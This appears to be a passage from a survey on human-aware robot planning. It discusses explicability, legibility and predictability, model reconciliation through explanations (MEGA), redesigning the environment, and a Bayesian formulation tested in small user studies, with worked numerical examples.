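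According to Chakraborti and colleagues, one advantage of learning from people is that the learned model is likely to reflect the limits of human planning. If people don't see the point of a clever shortcut, their labels will show this, whereas a hand-written M_h^R with a perfect planner would treat the shortcut as expected.

### How people rated the plans

Three small studies have compared explicable plans with optimal ones. In all three, raters judged individual actions, and the test problems were new to the planner.

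| Domain | Training data | Test problems | Test raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that builds towers | 23 plans labelled by hand | 8 | 13 | Average explicability 0.98, against 0.78 for the cheapest plans |
| Simulated autonomous car | 40 plans rated by 20 licensed drivers | 13 | 10 | Explicable plan scored higher on all 13 problems |
| Delivery robot | 40 samples, two raters per plan | 8 | 9 | Explicable plans scored higher |

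In the first study, Zhang and colleagues used a physical robot and blocks that looked alike, although some were heavy and took more effort to lift. In one problem, a heavy block stood on one side of the table. The least-effort plan was to build the tower on top of it, which took more actions than the raters thought necessary. In the explicable plan, the robot moved the heavy block. On a 1-to-10 scale of comprehensibility, the explicable plans averaged 9.65 and the least-effort plans 6.92 (p < 0.001).

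The only available label was "building tower", so raters were in effect judging only whether each action helped. Their labels agreed fairly well with their overall ratings, which suggests that the share of labelled actions captures how comprehensible a plan seems. This agreement doesn't resolve the objection from Chakraborti and colleagues, since nobody asked the raters beforehand what they expected. The gap between the planners would probably also be smaller in everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues chose test problems whose optimal plan was likely to look odd, which was true of only four of the 23 training problems.

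The car study covered lane changes, stop signs and parked emergency vehicles. In six of the 13 problems, the explicable plan was as efficient as any other. An ordinary planner could still have chosen a surprising plan in these cases, because it ranks plans only by efficiency. In the other seven, the explicable plan was less efficient.

The delivery robot brought drinks, parcels and electronic devices to people's desks. The plans its own model ranked best carried a cup and a device on the same tray. Some stacked the cup on top of the device, and raters gave these the lowest scores. The explicable plans took separate trips. A spilled drink would be a real loss, so the observer's model, which penalized carrying the two together, seems to have been more accurate than the robot's in this respect. The raters may have preferred separate trips simply because they were the better plan.

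Chakraborti and colleagues consider the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Kulkarni and colleagues open to this confusion between expectation and preference. Kulkarni and colleagues made the problem worse by building M_h^R for the car from a questionnaire about what the car "should" do. A driver can believe that a car should slow down for an obstacle without expecting this car to do so. The car raters also marked the actions after watching the whole simulation, so they could judge the early ones with hindsight. The study of HERB's reaches came closer to measuring expectation because participants drew the path in advance.

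### Agents that learn by trial and error

These planners all need a written model of the robot's actions and costs. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. Explicability can then become part of the reward, as it does in Miura and Zilberstein's observer-aware process, where the agent loses reward if its behaviour looks random. A distance from expected behaviour could serve the same purpose:

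total reward = task reward − λ × distance from expected behaviour

In the two-route example, a learning robot would discover after a few trips that the corridor has a cost of 9. If the distance is the extra cost in the observer's model, the robot would settle on the corridor when λ is above 0.5 and on the side passage when λ is below 0.5, just as the planner does with α. However, the robot learns nothing about the observer by driving into the wall, so the distance still has to come from an assumed M_h^R or from people's judgements.

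Labels are harder to turn into rewards than costs because a person's label for an action depends on what the robot did before. The state would have to include enough of the history to determine the label, which makes the problem larger, much as adding the observer's belief does for legibility.

### Many raters and one observer

A robot usually has to make sense to particular people, but the learned models describe an average rater. The car questionnaire gives an idea of how much the two can differ. Twenty drivers answered eight questions, and Kulkarni and colleagues built M_h^R from the majority answers, leaving out two questions on which the drivers were divided. One of these was whether the car should signal as soon as it starts to swerve from the middle of its lane, and 11 drivers said no.

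Even among the six questions that were kept, the drivers were unanimous on only one. All 20 wanted the car to signal before a lane change. At a four-way stop, five wanted it to wait until the intersection was clear, while the majority wanted it to go when its turn came. On each of the other four questions, between two and five drivers disagreed with the majority.

Kulkarni and colleagues do not say how many of the 20 drivers agreed with the majority on all six questions. The totals imply that between one and 15 did. If the answers to different questions were independent, it would be about a third. So the model may well be wrong about at least one rule for most of the people who helped to build it. That need not matter on every trip, because a rule about stop signs, for example, has no effect on a motorway.

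The evaluations leave it unclear how well the models work for individuals. For the car, Kulkarni and colleagues averaged the ten test raters' scores before comparing the plans, so the explicable plan could score higher even if it puzzled some raters. The large differences in the tower study are more reassuring, but people had little to disagree about in that task.

An observer's expectations also change with experience. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people will need explicable behaviour less as they get used to a robot's quirks. The 2020 paper by Kulkarni and colleagues includes this in the score for a repeated task. Each repetition multiplies the expected surprise by γ, so after T repetitions the total is

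total inexplicability = (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ) × inexplicability of one performance

With γ = 0.9, ten performances count as much as 6.5 first-time surprises. The value of γ is assumed rather than measured from people, and using a single γ for everybody has the same weakness as using a single M_h^R.

One solution would be to train a separate model for each observer. In a narrow domain, this might not take much work. Zhang and colleagues needed only 23 distinct plans for the tower robot, which one person could label. They turned these into about 15,000 training samples by renaming the blocks, which doesn't affect how people judge a plan. A household robot with hundreds of different tasks would need far more labels, and the observer's expectations might change during labelling.

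## Explaining a surprising action or changing the workspace instead

In the two-route example, both routes have a drawback for the scraping robot. The corridor has a cost of 9, compared with 8 for the side passage, but the side passage surprises an observer who believes that the corridor's cost is 6. Taking the corridor also leaves this false belief in place. The robot could correct the belief instead. An observer who knew that the arm scrapes the wall would expect the robot to take the side passage.

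### Correcting the observer's model

Model reconciliation means telling the observer facts about the agent until its plan looks reasonable in the observer's model. Sreedharan and colleagues define an explanation as a set E of changes to M_h^R. Each change adds something that is true in M^R or removes a belief that is false there, so the agent never tells the observer anything untrue. An explanation of the agent's best plan is sufficient, or "complete" in their terminology, if

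cost of the plan in (M_h^R + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (M_h^R + E)

An explanation is sufficient if, after hearing it, the observer's model contains no plan better than the agent's. Showing that the agent's plan would work is not enough, because other mistakes in the observer's model could still make a different plan look better.

One example is Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before driving. To move a block, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the danger will think that tucking is a waste of time. The single fact that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it.

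The robot could also list every difference between the two models. This is always sufficient, but the list may be long and mostly irrelevant. Listing only the differences that concern the plan's own actions may leave out why some other plan would fail. Much of the research is therefore about finding the shortest sufficient explanation.

The shortest explanation can stop working when the observer learns more. Suppose the person later learns that Fetch must also lower its torso before driving. They don't know that tucking in the arm lowers the torso, so they expect a separate crouching action, and the plan looks wrong again. Two other facts would have prevented this: driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking in the arm lowers it. No further true fact can overturn an explanation that gives both.

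An explanation can be shorter if the observer says which plan they had in mind. The robot then only has to show that its own plan is at least as good as that one.

### Weighing an explanation against a detour

A robot that always explains may have to talk a great deal, and one that always conforms may have to take costly detours. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner choose the plan and the explanation together. The plan has to work in M^R and be optimal in M_h^R + E. Among the combinations that meet both conditions, the planner looks for the one with the lowest value of

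|E| + α × (cost of the plan in M^R − lowest cost in M^R)

|E| is the number of changes in the explanation, and the bracket is the extra cost that the robot accepts in order to conform. The weight α is the number of facts the robot would explain to save one unit of cost. It works in the opposite direction to the α of explicable planning, where a higher value made the robot conform more. Here a higher value makes it explain more.

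The algorithm, called MEGA, searches through versions of the observer's model:

1. It starts with M_h^R as it is and an empty explanation.
2. It finds the optimal plans in the current version, picks the one that costs the robot least and calculates the score. It remembers the best score so far.
3. If that plan is also optimal in M^R, the search stops.
4. Otherwise, the algorithm creates new versions that each contain one more correction, and continues with the version that has the fewest corrections.

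Stopping at step 3 is safe because every remaining version needs at least as long an explanation, and the extra cost cannot be negative. The stopping rule doesn't depend on α, so a robot can search once and then apply a different α to the stored results.

For the scraping robot, the search needs to compare only two versions of the observer's model. In the uncorrected version, the optimal plan is the corridor, whose actual cost is one unit higher than necessary, so it scores 0 + α × 1. Once the observer knows the corridor's actual cost, the side passage is optimal and scores 1 + α × 0. The robot therefore takes the corridor without explanation if α is below 1, and takes the side passage with an explanation if α is above 1. These scores treat the correction as one fact. If it were encoded as deleting the old cost and adding the new one, it would count as two, and the threshold would rise to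 2.

When the agent's model and the human's differ in several ways, the best choice can be to adapt the plan partly to the human's expectations and explain the rest. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that has to take a photograph inside a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on an old map. Rubble blocks the route that the commander expects. The robot's best route uses a passage opened by the collapse, but to justify this route the robot has to report three changes to the map. Alternatively, it can clear some movable rubble and take another route. This second plan is the closest to what the commander expects, but the robot still has to report one change. Because it requires two fewer reported changes, the second plan is better if α times its extra cost is less than 2.

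The search can be slow because every version of the observer's model is a new planning problem, and ten differences between the robot's model and the observer's allow 1,024 versions. In tests with a Mars rover and a robot barman, explanations of three to six facts were enough to cover ten differences, but finding them took between 53 seconds and 93 minutes. These tests used a faster variant that checks only one optimal plan per version, and Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that its explanations may be longer than necessary. But the robot searches before it acts, so nobody has to wait for an answer.

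### Leaving some of the surprise

MEGA requires the observer to be fully convinced. Sreedharan and colleagues give a more general objective that also permits a plan to remain somewhat surprising:

α × cost of plan + β × cost of explanation + γ × surprise that remains

Let α be 1 and measure surprise by the extra cost that the observer sees. The scraping robot's three options then score 9 for the corridor, 8 + β for the side passage with an explanation, and 8 + 2γ for the side passage without one. Taking the side passage without explaining it is best if γ is below both 0.5 and β/2, as it might be when the only observer is an indifferent guard in an otherwise empty building.

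*Planning with Explanatory Actions* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) makes explanation part of the plan. Telling the observer a fact becomes an action with its own cost, which an ordinary planner can place among the other actions. The planner can also handle limits on communication, such as when a robot can transmit only from certain rooms.

This approach accounts for what the observer learns by watching. If a door opens only when it is unlocked, an observer who sees it open knows that it was unlocked, so the robot doesn't have to mention it. Watching helps less in the two-route example. The observer already knew that the robot could use the side passage, and seeing it do so doesn't show what would have happened in the corridor.

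Speech can also replace special behaviour for legibility and predictability. A robot can announce its goal instead of taking a detour to reveal it. For predictability, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the robot commit to doing certain steps in a certain order, which rules out some of the ways it could complete its plan.

### How people gave and used explanations

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2019), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested these ideas with maps of a disaster site. In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot. They saw the true map with a plan on it and marked corrections on a teammate's outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan was valid and optimal.

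The 12 people given no further instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps, which took little effort because the maps differed in few places. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were the shortest that sufficed. People can evidently find such explanations, but they didn't look for them unless asked. The researchers had shown everybody how to mark corrections, so the experiment is weak evidence that people would explain plans this way unprompted. Many participants added written remarks, some of which compared the plan's cost with that of an alternative.

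In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for getting an explanation. After seeing an explanation, people usually gave the right answer. Most also said they had come to trust the robot more, although the experiment had no comparison group without explanations.

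*Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2019) compared three kinds of plan in this experiment. The averages were as follows.

| Plan | Facts explained | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan the commander expects | 0 | 16 |

If the three averages came from a single task, MEGA would choose the expected plan for α below about 0.13, the balanced plan up to 0.5 and the robot's best plan above that. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because the averages come from different sets of responses. Still, a plan that came with a single explained fact cost the robot about half as much as full conformity.

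The commanders asked for explanations of balanced plans about as often as they did for the robot's best plans. Chakraborti and colleagues had expected this, since both look suboptimal until the robot explains them. Commanders asked less often about plans that were optimal on their own map, but they still did so almost a third of the time, though that is only about four requests in 13 responses.

The scoring encouraged caution. Asking for an explanation took 5 points off a participant's score, which was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 7 percentage points. Participants had also been warned of a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible plan. But they also failed to ask about many plans that were suboptimal on their map. The share was 20–25% in one published account and about 40% in the other. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these missed questions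 to the limits of human inference, which MEGA does not account for because it assumes that the observer plans perfectly.

Neither experiment let people choose between explaining and conforming. The people who played the robot had to explain a plan they were given, and the commanders only judged plans. The experiments therefore don't show what a person in the robot's position would choose, or what value of α observers would prefer. The commanders seemed to fall into two groups, one much keener on explanations than the other, so a single α may not suit everybody.

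### Altering the environment

In a warehouse or a restaurant, a third option is to change the workspace so that people expect the robot's good plan. Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot waiter that carries food from a kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to pass between the tables, but it can't, so its detour looks odd. If the owner puts up barriers between the tables, customers can see that the way is closed and will expect the detour, though the robot behaves just as it did before.

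The designer has a list of possible changes, each with a cost, and a set of tasks with their probabilities. Over T rounds, the best set of changes minimises

a × total surprise + b × cost of the changes + c × T × average cost of the robot's plan

The letters a, b and c are weights. The third term is necessary because some changes, such as locking the robot in a cage, make it easy to understand by making it useless. For each possible set of changes, the algorithm calculates the most explicable plan for every task.

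Kulkarni and colleagues allowed barriers in six places in the restaurant, which gives 64 possible designs. The weights were a = 1, b = 30 and c = 0.25. When the robot served each customer once, the algorithm added no barriers, whether there was one booth to serve or two. When the robot served each customer up to ten times, the algorithm added two barriers, and the detour became completely explicable.

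Repetition matters because the owner pays for a barrier once, while without it the robot would surprise a customer at every visit. Suppose each barrier costs one unit and the detour looks four steps too long. On the exponential cost measure, the detour scores e⁴ = 54.6 and an expected route scores 1, so the barriers remove 53.6 points of surprise per visit. Their weighted cost is 60, so they are not worth installing for a single visit but easily are for ten.

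### When surprise fades

Kulkarni and colleagues discount repeated surprises by a factor γ, so each repetition counts less than the one before. With γ = 0.9, even endless repetition adds up to only ten first-time surprises. A change to the workspace that costs more than this total is never worthwhile, however long the robot works there.

The table applies this to the scraping robot. It shows the total cost beyond the 8 units per trip that the side passage requires, counting one unit of surprise as one unit of cost. The barrier closes the corridor and is assumed to cost 12 units.

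| Trips | Corridor every time | Side passage, unexplained | Barrier and side passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.0 | 12 |
| 20 | 20 | 17.6 | 12 |
| 50 | 50 | 19.9 | 12 |

Conforming by taking the corridor has the lowest cost for a few trips, but that cost keeps growing while the observer's surprise at the side passage levels off. From the 17th trip on, the side passage costs less than the corridor, even without an explanation. The barrier is the best of the three after 12 trips, but it would never be worth building if it cost more than 20. A single explanation could cost less than any of the three if the observer remembers it.

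This calculation assumes that the same person watches every trip. In a busy restaurant, most customers are new, so their surprise doesn't fade and the robot would have to explain itself to each of them, whereas everybody can see a barrier. The right γ probably also depends on the behaviour, since people may get used to a harmless detour faster than to a robot that brushes past their chair.

The surprise can level off while a design continues to require extra effort from the robot. Kulkarni and colleagues tested their method on 20 simulated design problems in each of three standard planning domains, without human observers. The table gives the average results for ten rounds.

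| Domain | What the observer wrongly believes | Change in surprise | Change in the robot's plan cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | The robot can pick up several blocks at once | −85% | +10% |
| Moving on a grid | The robot can move diagonally | −59% | 0% |
| Delivering parcels by truck | Loading and unloading don't depend on where the driver is | −39% | +15% |

On the grid, the changes only removed moves that the robot could never make, so its plans stayed the same. The average there depends heavily on a few extreme problems, because the exponential measure greatly magnifies long detours. In the parcel domain, the changes required the driver to get out before loading or unloading, which lengthened the plans. In a further test on one parcel problem, the algorithm made changes for short horizons. It made none for a horizon of 50 rounds, at any of the four weights tested for surprise,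 because over that many rounds the extra work outweighed the remaining surprise.

Kulkarni and colleagues note that changing the workspace may, in practice, only mean notifying people of a new rule. In that case the change is partly an explanation given in advance, and it depends on people reading and remembering the notice.

### When an option is unavailable

A robot can't follow the plan an observer expects if that plan is impossible or dangerous for it. The robot waiter can't get between the tables, and Fetch would risk falling if it drove with its arm out.

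Explaining requires a communication channel and an observer with time to listen. A rover on Mars may have little bandwidth, and the commander of a rescue operation may be busy with other teams. A robot that has to act at once may not have time for a search like MEGA's. The robot and the observer also need a shared vocabulary. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that many systems learn their models from data and represent the world in terms that users don't understand. They propose learning a translation from users' examples of concepts, which takes extra work and can introduce errors. Even an observer who has all the facts may be unable to work out that the plan is optimal.

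Changing the environment requires control over it and a reasonably stable set of tasks. A rescue robot has neither in a collapsed building, and a delivery robot can't put up barriers in a customer's hallway. Different tasks can also call for incompatible changes. Kulkarni and colleagues, who count changes to the robot as design, give the example of wheels, which help on a flat floor but not on a staircase. In such cases, they suggest changing the environment for some tasks and having the robot act explicably in the others.

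## How the three properties conflict and coincide

An agent that can neither explain itself nor change its surroundings has to rely on its behaviour alone, so the same few actions have to look reasonable, reveal its goal and show how it will continue. One plan can sometimes do all three, but the agent often has to give up some of one property to gain more of another.

### Pairs of properties on a grid

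Chakraborti and colleagues compare the properties on a small grid, where a robot moves from cell to cell and cannot go backwards. Their drawings have no numbers, but one can calculate them for a similar grid. Suppose three goals lie three rows ahead of the robot: one straight ahead, one two columns to the left and one two columns to the right. The robot is heading for the left one. This takes at least five moves, two to the left and three forwards, which it can make in any of ten orders. The observer starts with equal priors over the goals, expects a shortest route and considers all the shortest routes to a goal equally likely.

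| First moves | Observer's belief in the left goal | Shortest ways to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 0.27 | 6 |
| Left | 1 | 4 |
| Left, left | 1 | 1 |

All three beginnings belong to a shortest route, so all three are explicable. Moving forwards first is illegible because it lowers the observer's belief in the left goal from 0.33 to 0.27. Every shortest route to the middle goal begins this way, but only six of the ten shortest routes to each outer goal do. The move is also unpredictable, because six ways to finish are still possible even if the observer knows the goal. If the robot moves left first, its goal is clear, but the observer still cannot predict the order of the remaining moves. A second move to the left leaves only one possible order.

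In this grid, the robot can be explicable, legible and predictable without taking a longer route, because it can choose among many equally short ones. A hand reaching across an open table has only one shortest path, so any path that reveals the goal sooner is longer.

The detour of the robot with the protruding arm was predictable but inexplicable. The 2020 paper by Sreedharan and colleagues adds further combinations. Their office robot can move down, left or right and never enters a cell twice. It is fetching coffee, but the floor manager thinks it may be fetching either coffee or the mail. They compare four beginnings:

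- A direct path that suits both goals is explicable but illegible.
- A path that is optimal only for the coffee is explicable and legible.
- Five odd moves that leave only one path, the same for both goals, are predictable but neither explicable nor legible.
- A long detour that puts the mail out of reach is legible on the 2013 definition but inexplicable.

### Why the original scores cannot be added

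A designer who wants some of each property can't easily combine them by adding up the three scores, because each original definition describes a different observer.

| Property | Models the observer considers | Is the agent's own model among them? | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicability | One | Not necessarily | Distance from the expected plan |
| Legibility | One for each candidate goal | Yes | Probability of the true goal |
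| Predictability | One | Yes | Probability or number of completions |

Chakraborti and colleagues are slightly less strict about goals. A plan can be explicable or predictable even if the observer is wrong about the goal, for example if the robot achieves the expected goal on the way to its real one. For legibility, the robot's goal only has to correspond to one of the candidates.

Even so, no observer fits all three rows. An observer must be unsure of the goal to learn anything about it from a legible plan, but then has no single expected plan from which to measure a distance. In the two-route example with its original costs, the side passage is 2 units worse than the expected route if the goal is B, but 6 units worse if it is A.

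The scores also have different units. Suppose the robot maximised w × legibility − distance, with the distance calculated for goal B. It would take the side passage if w were above about 3.9. If the designer recorded the same distances in units half as large and adjusted β to match, the threshold would double, even though the observer had not changed.

### One observer with several models

The 2020 account by Sreedharan and colleagues replaces these observers with a single one who considers several models of the agent and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. The observer also considers the unknown-model hypothesis, M^0, that none of these models explains the agent, perhaps because the agent has broken down or is doing something the observer hasn't thought of.

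Under M^0, every possible behaviour is equally likely, as if the agent acted at random. The observer initially considers M^0 less likely than the other models. But when the agent does something very improbable under all the others, M^0 becomes the better explanation, because odd behaviour is as probable as any other under M^0.

The three revised scores come from the observer's beliefs after seeing a prefix:

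Explicability = 1 − P(M^0 | prefix)

Legibility = Σ P(M | prefix), over the models other than M^0 that have the agent's true goal

Predictability = P(completion | prefix), averaged over the models as before, but now including M^0

A behaviour is explicable if at least one of the observer's models accounts for it, even if that model is wrong. It is legible only if the observer believes models that have the agent's true goal. An agent can't always achieve a high legibility score, because the observer might not have a model with that goal. The score also works for other features of the agent, such as its abilities, if the designer substitutes them for the goal.

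### What M^0 does to the detour

In the two-route example, let the priors be 0.45 for goal A, 0.45 for goal B and 0.10 for M^0. Under M^0, the robot is equally likely to take either route and equally likely to continue to either goal. The side passage has a probability of 0.119 under goal B, so its weight is 0.45 × 0.119 = 0.054. Its weight is 0.001 under goal A and 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 under M^0. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the beliefs in the table. For predictability, the three corridor variants count as separate completions.

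| At the fork | Corridor | Side passage |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in A | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Belief in B (legibility) | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Belief in M^0 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Explicability | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Predictability | 0.16 | 0.75 |

Without M^0, the side passage led the observer to give B a probability of 0.98. With M^0, the observer rules out A but thinks it nearly as likely that something is wrong with the robot as that it is heading for B. The side passage is still more legible than the corridor, but only by 0.07. It is also less predictable than before, when an observer who knew the goal gave its only completion a probability of 1. This observer has to allow for a random agent that might continue to A.

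In the next table, the extra cost of the side passage for B varies. The route's cost is always four units higher for A than for B, so the evidence it provides against A hardly changes.

| Extra cost for B | Belief in B without M^0 | Belief in B with M^0 | Belief in M^0 | Belief in B after the corridor, with M^0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
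| 4 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

The score without M^0 stays near 0.98 because it depends only on how much better the detour suits B than A. With M^0, the score also depends on whether the detour is a reasonable way to reach B. A small detour helps the observer a great deal, but once the extra cost exceeds about 2.3, the corridor is more legible. The effect is largest for the long loop, which costs 20. If M^0 makes all three routes equally likely, the loop reduces the belief in B from 0.99995 to about one in 100,000. Dragan and Srinivasa's trust region rules out such detours with a cap that the designer sets, whereas here the detours score low because of the observer's beliefs.

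However, the result depends heavily on the prior for M^0, which Sreedharan and colleagues specify only as smaller than the others. With a prior of 0.01 and an extra cost of 2, the side passage gives B a probability of 0.90. With a prior above about 0.13, the side passage is less legible than the corridor. The robot may therefore need a different plan for an observer who has often seen it fail than for one who trusts it.

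### Judging during execution or afterwards

The scores above apply at the fork, but an observer may also judge the behaviour at other times. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, give each step i a weight α_i. For all three properties, the agent then minimises a cost of this form:

cost = Σ α_i × (1 − score after step i)

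If all the weight is on the last step, only the finished behaviour counts. Spreading the weight over the steps suits an observer who judges the behaviour throughout. If only step k has weight, the agent can do anything in the first k − 1 steps without penalty, as long as the behaviour scores well at step k.

Predictability has no use once the agent has finished, at least if the observer saw everything, because nothing is left to predict. Legibility usually matters less by then too, since the outcome reveals the goal. But Chakraborti and colleagues note that one outcome can satisfy several goals, because a goal specifies only some facts. If a robot has put clean cups on a table, it may have wanted to clean the cups, lay the table or both.

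Explicability can rise or fall over time. In the two-route example, arrival at B rules out goal A and half of the random behaviours. The side passage's explicability rises from 0.52 at the fork to 0.68 on arrival, while the corridor's stays at 0.94. The arrival figures are also the final beliefs in B, so the legibility ranking reverses. The side passage is ahead by 0.51 to 0.44 at the fork but behind by 0.68 to 0.94 on arrival. If these are the only two moments that count, the side passage is more legible only when the fork has more than about 79% of the weight.

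Predictability during execution depends on how far ahead the observer has to predict. This can be to the end or, as in the work of Lepers and colleagues, only one step. On the grid with three goals, a robot that has moved left once can finish in four ways, so the observer has a one-in-four chance of guessing all its remaining moves. Three of those four ways continue forwards, so a guess that the next move is forwards has a three-in-four chance of being right.

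Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that an observer can carry beliefs over from one interaction to the next for legibility and predictability, but that doing so for explicability needs more care. In the two-route example, if the robot goes to B again by the side passage, and the observer now knows the goal but still has a belief of 0.32 in M^0 from the first trip, explicability falls from 0.68 to 0.34. The second identical detour therefore makes the robot look more random. Kulkarni and colleagues assumed the opposite when they discounted repeated surprises. The two views are compatible if the observer forms a new explicit model after the first trip, such as "this robot avoids corridors". The observer has to add this model because M^0 indicates only that one is missing.

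### The older definitions as special cases

Explicability in its older sense follows if the observer has one explicit model, M_h^R, besides M^0, and judges the whole plan. If u is the probability of any one plan under M^0, Bayes' rule gives

P(M_h^R | plan) = 1 / (1 + u × P(M^0) / (P(plan | M_h^R) × P(M_h^R)))

Explicability rises with the probability of the plan under M_h^R. With noisy rationality, that probability falls as the plan's cost in M_h^R rises above the optimum, so plans rank the same as they would with a cost-based distance. In the published derivation, explicability is proportional to P(plan | M_h^R). This isn't strictly true, because the normalising factor varies from plan to plan, but the ranking is unaffected.

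The parameter β connects the different versions of explicability. As β approaches infinity, only optimal plans remain possible, which gives the yes-or-no version. At β = 0, the explicit model is identical to M^0. For any β above zero, plans rank in the same order as under the 2013 notion of predictability, exp(−C).

The derivation covers only distances based on cost. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues state the general condition that the probability an observer assigns to a plan must fall as the plan's distance from the expected plans grows. A designer who uses a distance that compares actions or states would have to assume that people's expectations meet this condition.

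Legibility in its older sense assumes that M^0 has a prior of zero, that the models differ only in their goals, that the agent's own model is among them, and that early steps have more weight than late ones. The score is then the probability of the true goal, and the side passage again scores 0.98.

For predictability, M^0 again has a prior of zero, and the observer's only explicit model matches the agent's own. The measure then reduces to the probability of the completion given the prefix, as Fisac and colleagues defined it. Putting all the weight on step t gives their t-predictability.

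Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that the assumptions earlier researchers made kept explicability and legibility separate. Researchers studying explicability gave the observer only one model, so a legible plan had nothing to reveal, while those studying legibility left out M^0, so no behaviour could be inexplicable.

### Surprise and the alternatives

The 2020 paper also tests new implications of the account in three user studies on Mechanical Turk. One is that the explicability of a plan depends on what else the agent could have done. An observer should be more surprised by the agent's plan when there are many better ones than when there are few, even if the plan is no further from the optimum.

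Suppose the observer in the two-route example knows that the goal is B, and assigns a prior of 0.9 to that model and 0.1 to M^0. The side passage then has an explicability of 0.68. If the corridor's three variants count as separate plans, the side passage's explicability falls to 0.61, even though it is still only 2 units worse than the best route.

Each participant saw two nearly identical maps side by side, one of which offered more routes to the goal, and rated the robot's plan on each from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). Sreedharan and colleagues swapped the left and right maps for some participants. They analysed only the responses from people who said they had expected a straight line, which left 22 of 34. Average surprise was 8.23 on the map with more routes and 7.59 on the other (p = 0.04). The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and comes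 from a small group, after about a third of the responses were excluded.

The study also doesn't test a less intuitive effect of M^0. If the designer adds two useless routes to the example instead of two good ones, the explicability of the side passage rises to 0.81. An agent acting at random now has more useless routes to choose from, so it is less likely to take the side passage by chance. This is reasonable up to a point, but it makes the score depend on which absurd behaviours the designer lists.

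### One supporting model or two

It also follows that the number of models supporting a behaviour should not affect its explicability. A path that fits both coffee and mail should be no more surprising than one that fits only coffee, as long as the total belief in explicit models is the same.

For this study, Sreedharan and colleagues gave each participant one map and told them that the robot might be fetching coffee, fetching mail or doing something unknown. They restricted the robot's movements so that the two paths had almost equal scores, 0.9912 for the path that fitted both goals and 0.9903 for the path that fitted only coffee. The priors in the calculation (0.445, 0.445 and 0.01) add up to only 0.90, but this slip makes no practical difference, because using 0.495 for each goal would change the scores to 0.992 and 0.991.

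After excluding people who misread the possible goals, the researchers had 32 responses for the path with two supporting models and 31 for the other. Average surprise on a seven-point scale was 2.22 for the path with two supporting models and 1.87 for the other (p = 0.4). Judging by the p-value, the data are compatible with anything from about half a point less surprise for the path with two supporting models to more than a point more, so they don't show that the two paths are equally surprising. Both paths also scored near the bottom of the scale, which left little room for a difference.

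### Are inexplicable plans illegible?

The most important implication for design is that inexplicable plans are also illegible. This follows from the account's definitions. Explicability is the total belief in all explicit models, and legibility is the total belief in only some of them, so legibility can never exceed explicability. An illegible plan can still be explicable, as with the corridor, which has an explicability of 0.94 but a legibility of only 0.44.

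The third study tested whether people behave this way. Participants saw the beginning of a path and guessed the robot's goal. The instructions named mail and coffee as goals but allowed for other tasks, and the map also showed an unmentioned plant and trash bin. The robot couldn't move backwards. On one map it went so far to the right that it could no longer reach the mail, which the older definition treats as strong evidence for coffee. On the other map it took an expected path to the coffee.

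| Path | People after exclusions | Most common answer | Number who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd path that rules out mail | 30 | Neither coffee nor mail | 27 |
| Expected path to the coffee | 31 | Coffee | 28 |

The difference is large and clearly contradicts the older score for the odd path, but it is weaker evidence for M^0 in particular. People who answered "neither" may have thought the robot was heading for the trash bin, which is an additional explicit goal rather than an unknown one. A third group that saw the same odd path without the extra objects and instructions would have helped separate the two explanations. The responses of Dragan and Srinivasa's viewers provide some independent support, because they believed more strongly in "neither goal" when the dot exaggerated too much.

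Sreedharan and colleagues take the result to mean that an agent can't achieve legibility by sacrificing explicability. This claim is stronger than their formulas imply. When the side passage costs one unit more than the corridor, taking it lowers the robot's explicability from 0.94 to 0.71 but raises its legibility from 0.40 to 0.70. Explicability limits how legible a plan can be, but the most legible plan available can still be well below the maximum explicability. The smaller detour in Miura and Zilberstein's maze is a similar compromise.

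Legibility may even require some surprise. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* that an action communicates a goal if it is unexpected at first, so that the observer looks for an explanation, but makes more sense once the observer knows the goal. The grid robot's first move to the left is an example. An observer who considers the three goals equally likely gives that move a probability of only 0.13, but under the left goal its probability is 0.4 and it is part of an optimal route. The move is surprising only while the observer doesn't know the goal, so it doesn't conflict with explicability. The office robot's long detour, by contrast, remains strange even to somebody who knows that its goal is to get coffee.

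Sreedharan and colleagues themselves raise a possible reply to the claim. An observer who knows that the agent is trying to be legible may forgive a detour as communication. None of their three studies tested this, but the two-route example shows what would follow. Suppose the observer thinks there is an even chance that the robot signals. A signalling robot always takes the side passage if it is bound for B and the corridor if it is bound for A, while a robot that doesn't signal chooses as before. With M^0 at its prior of 0.10, an observer who sees the robot take the side passage now gives B a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.51.

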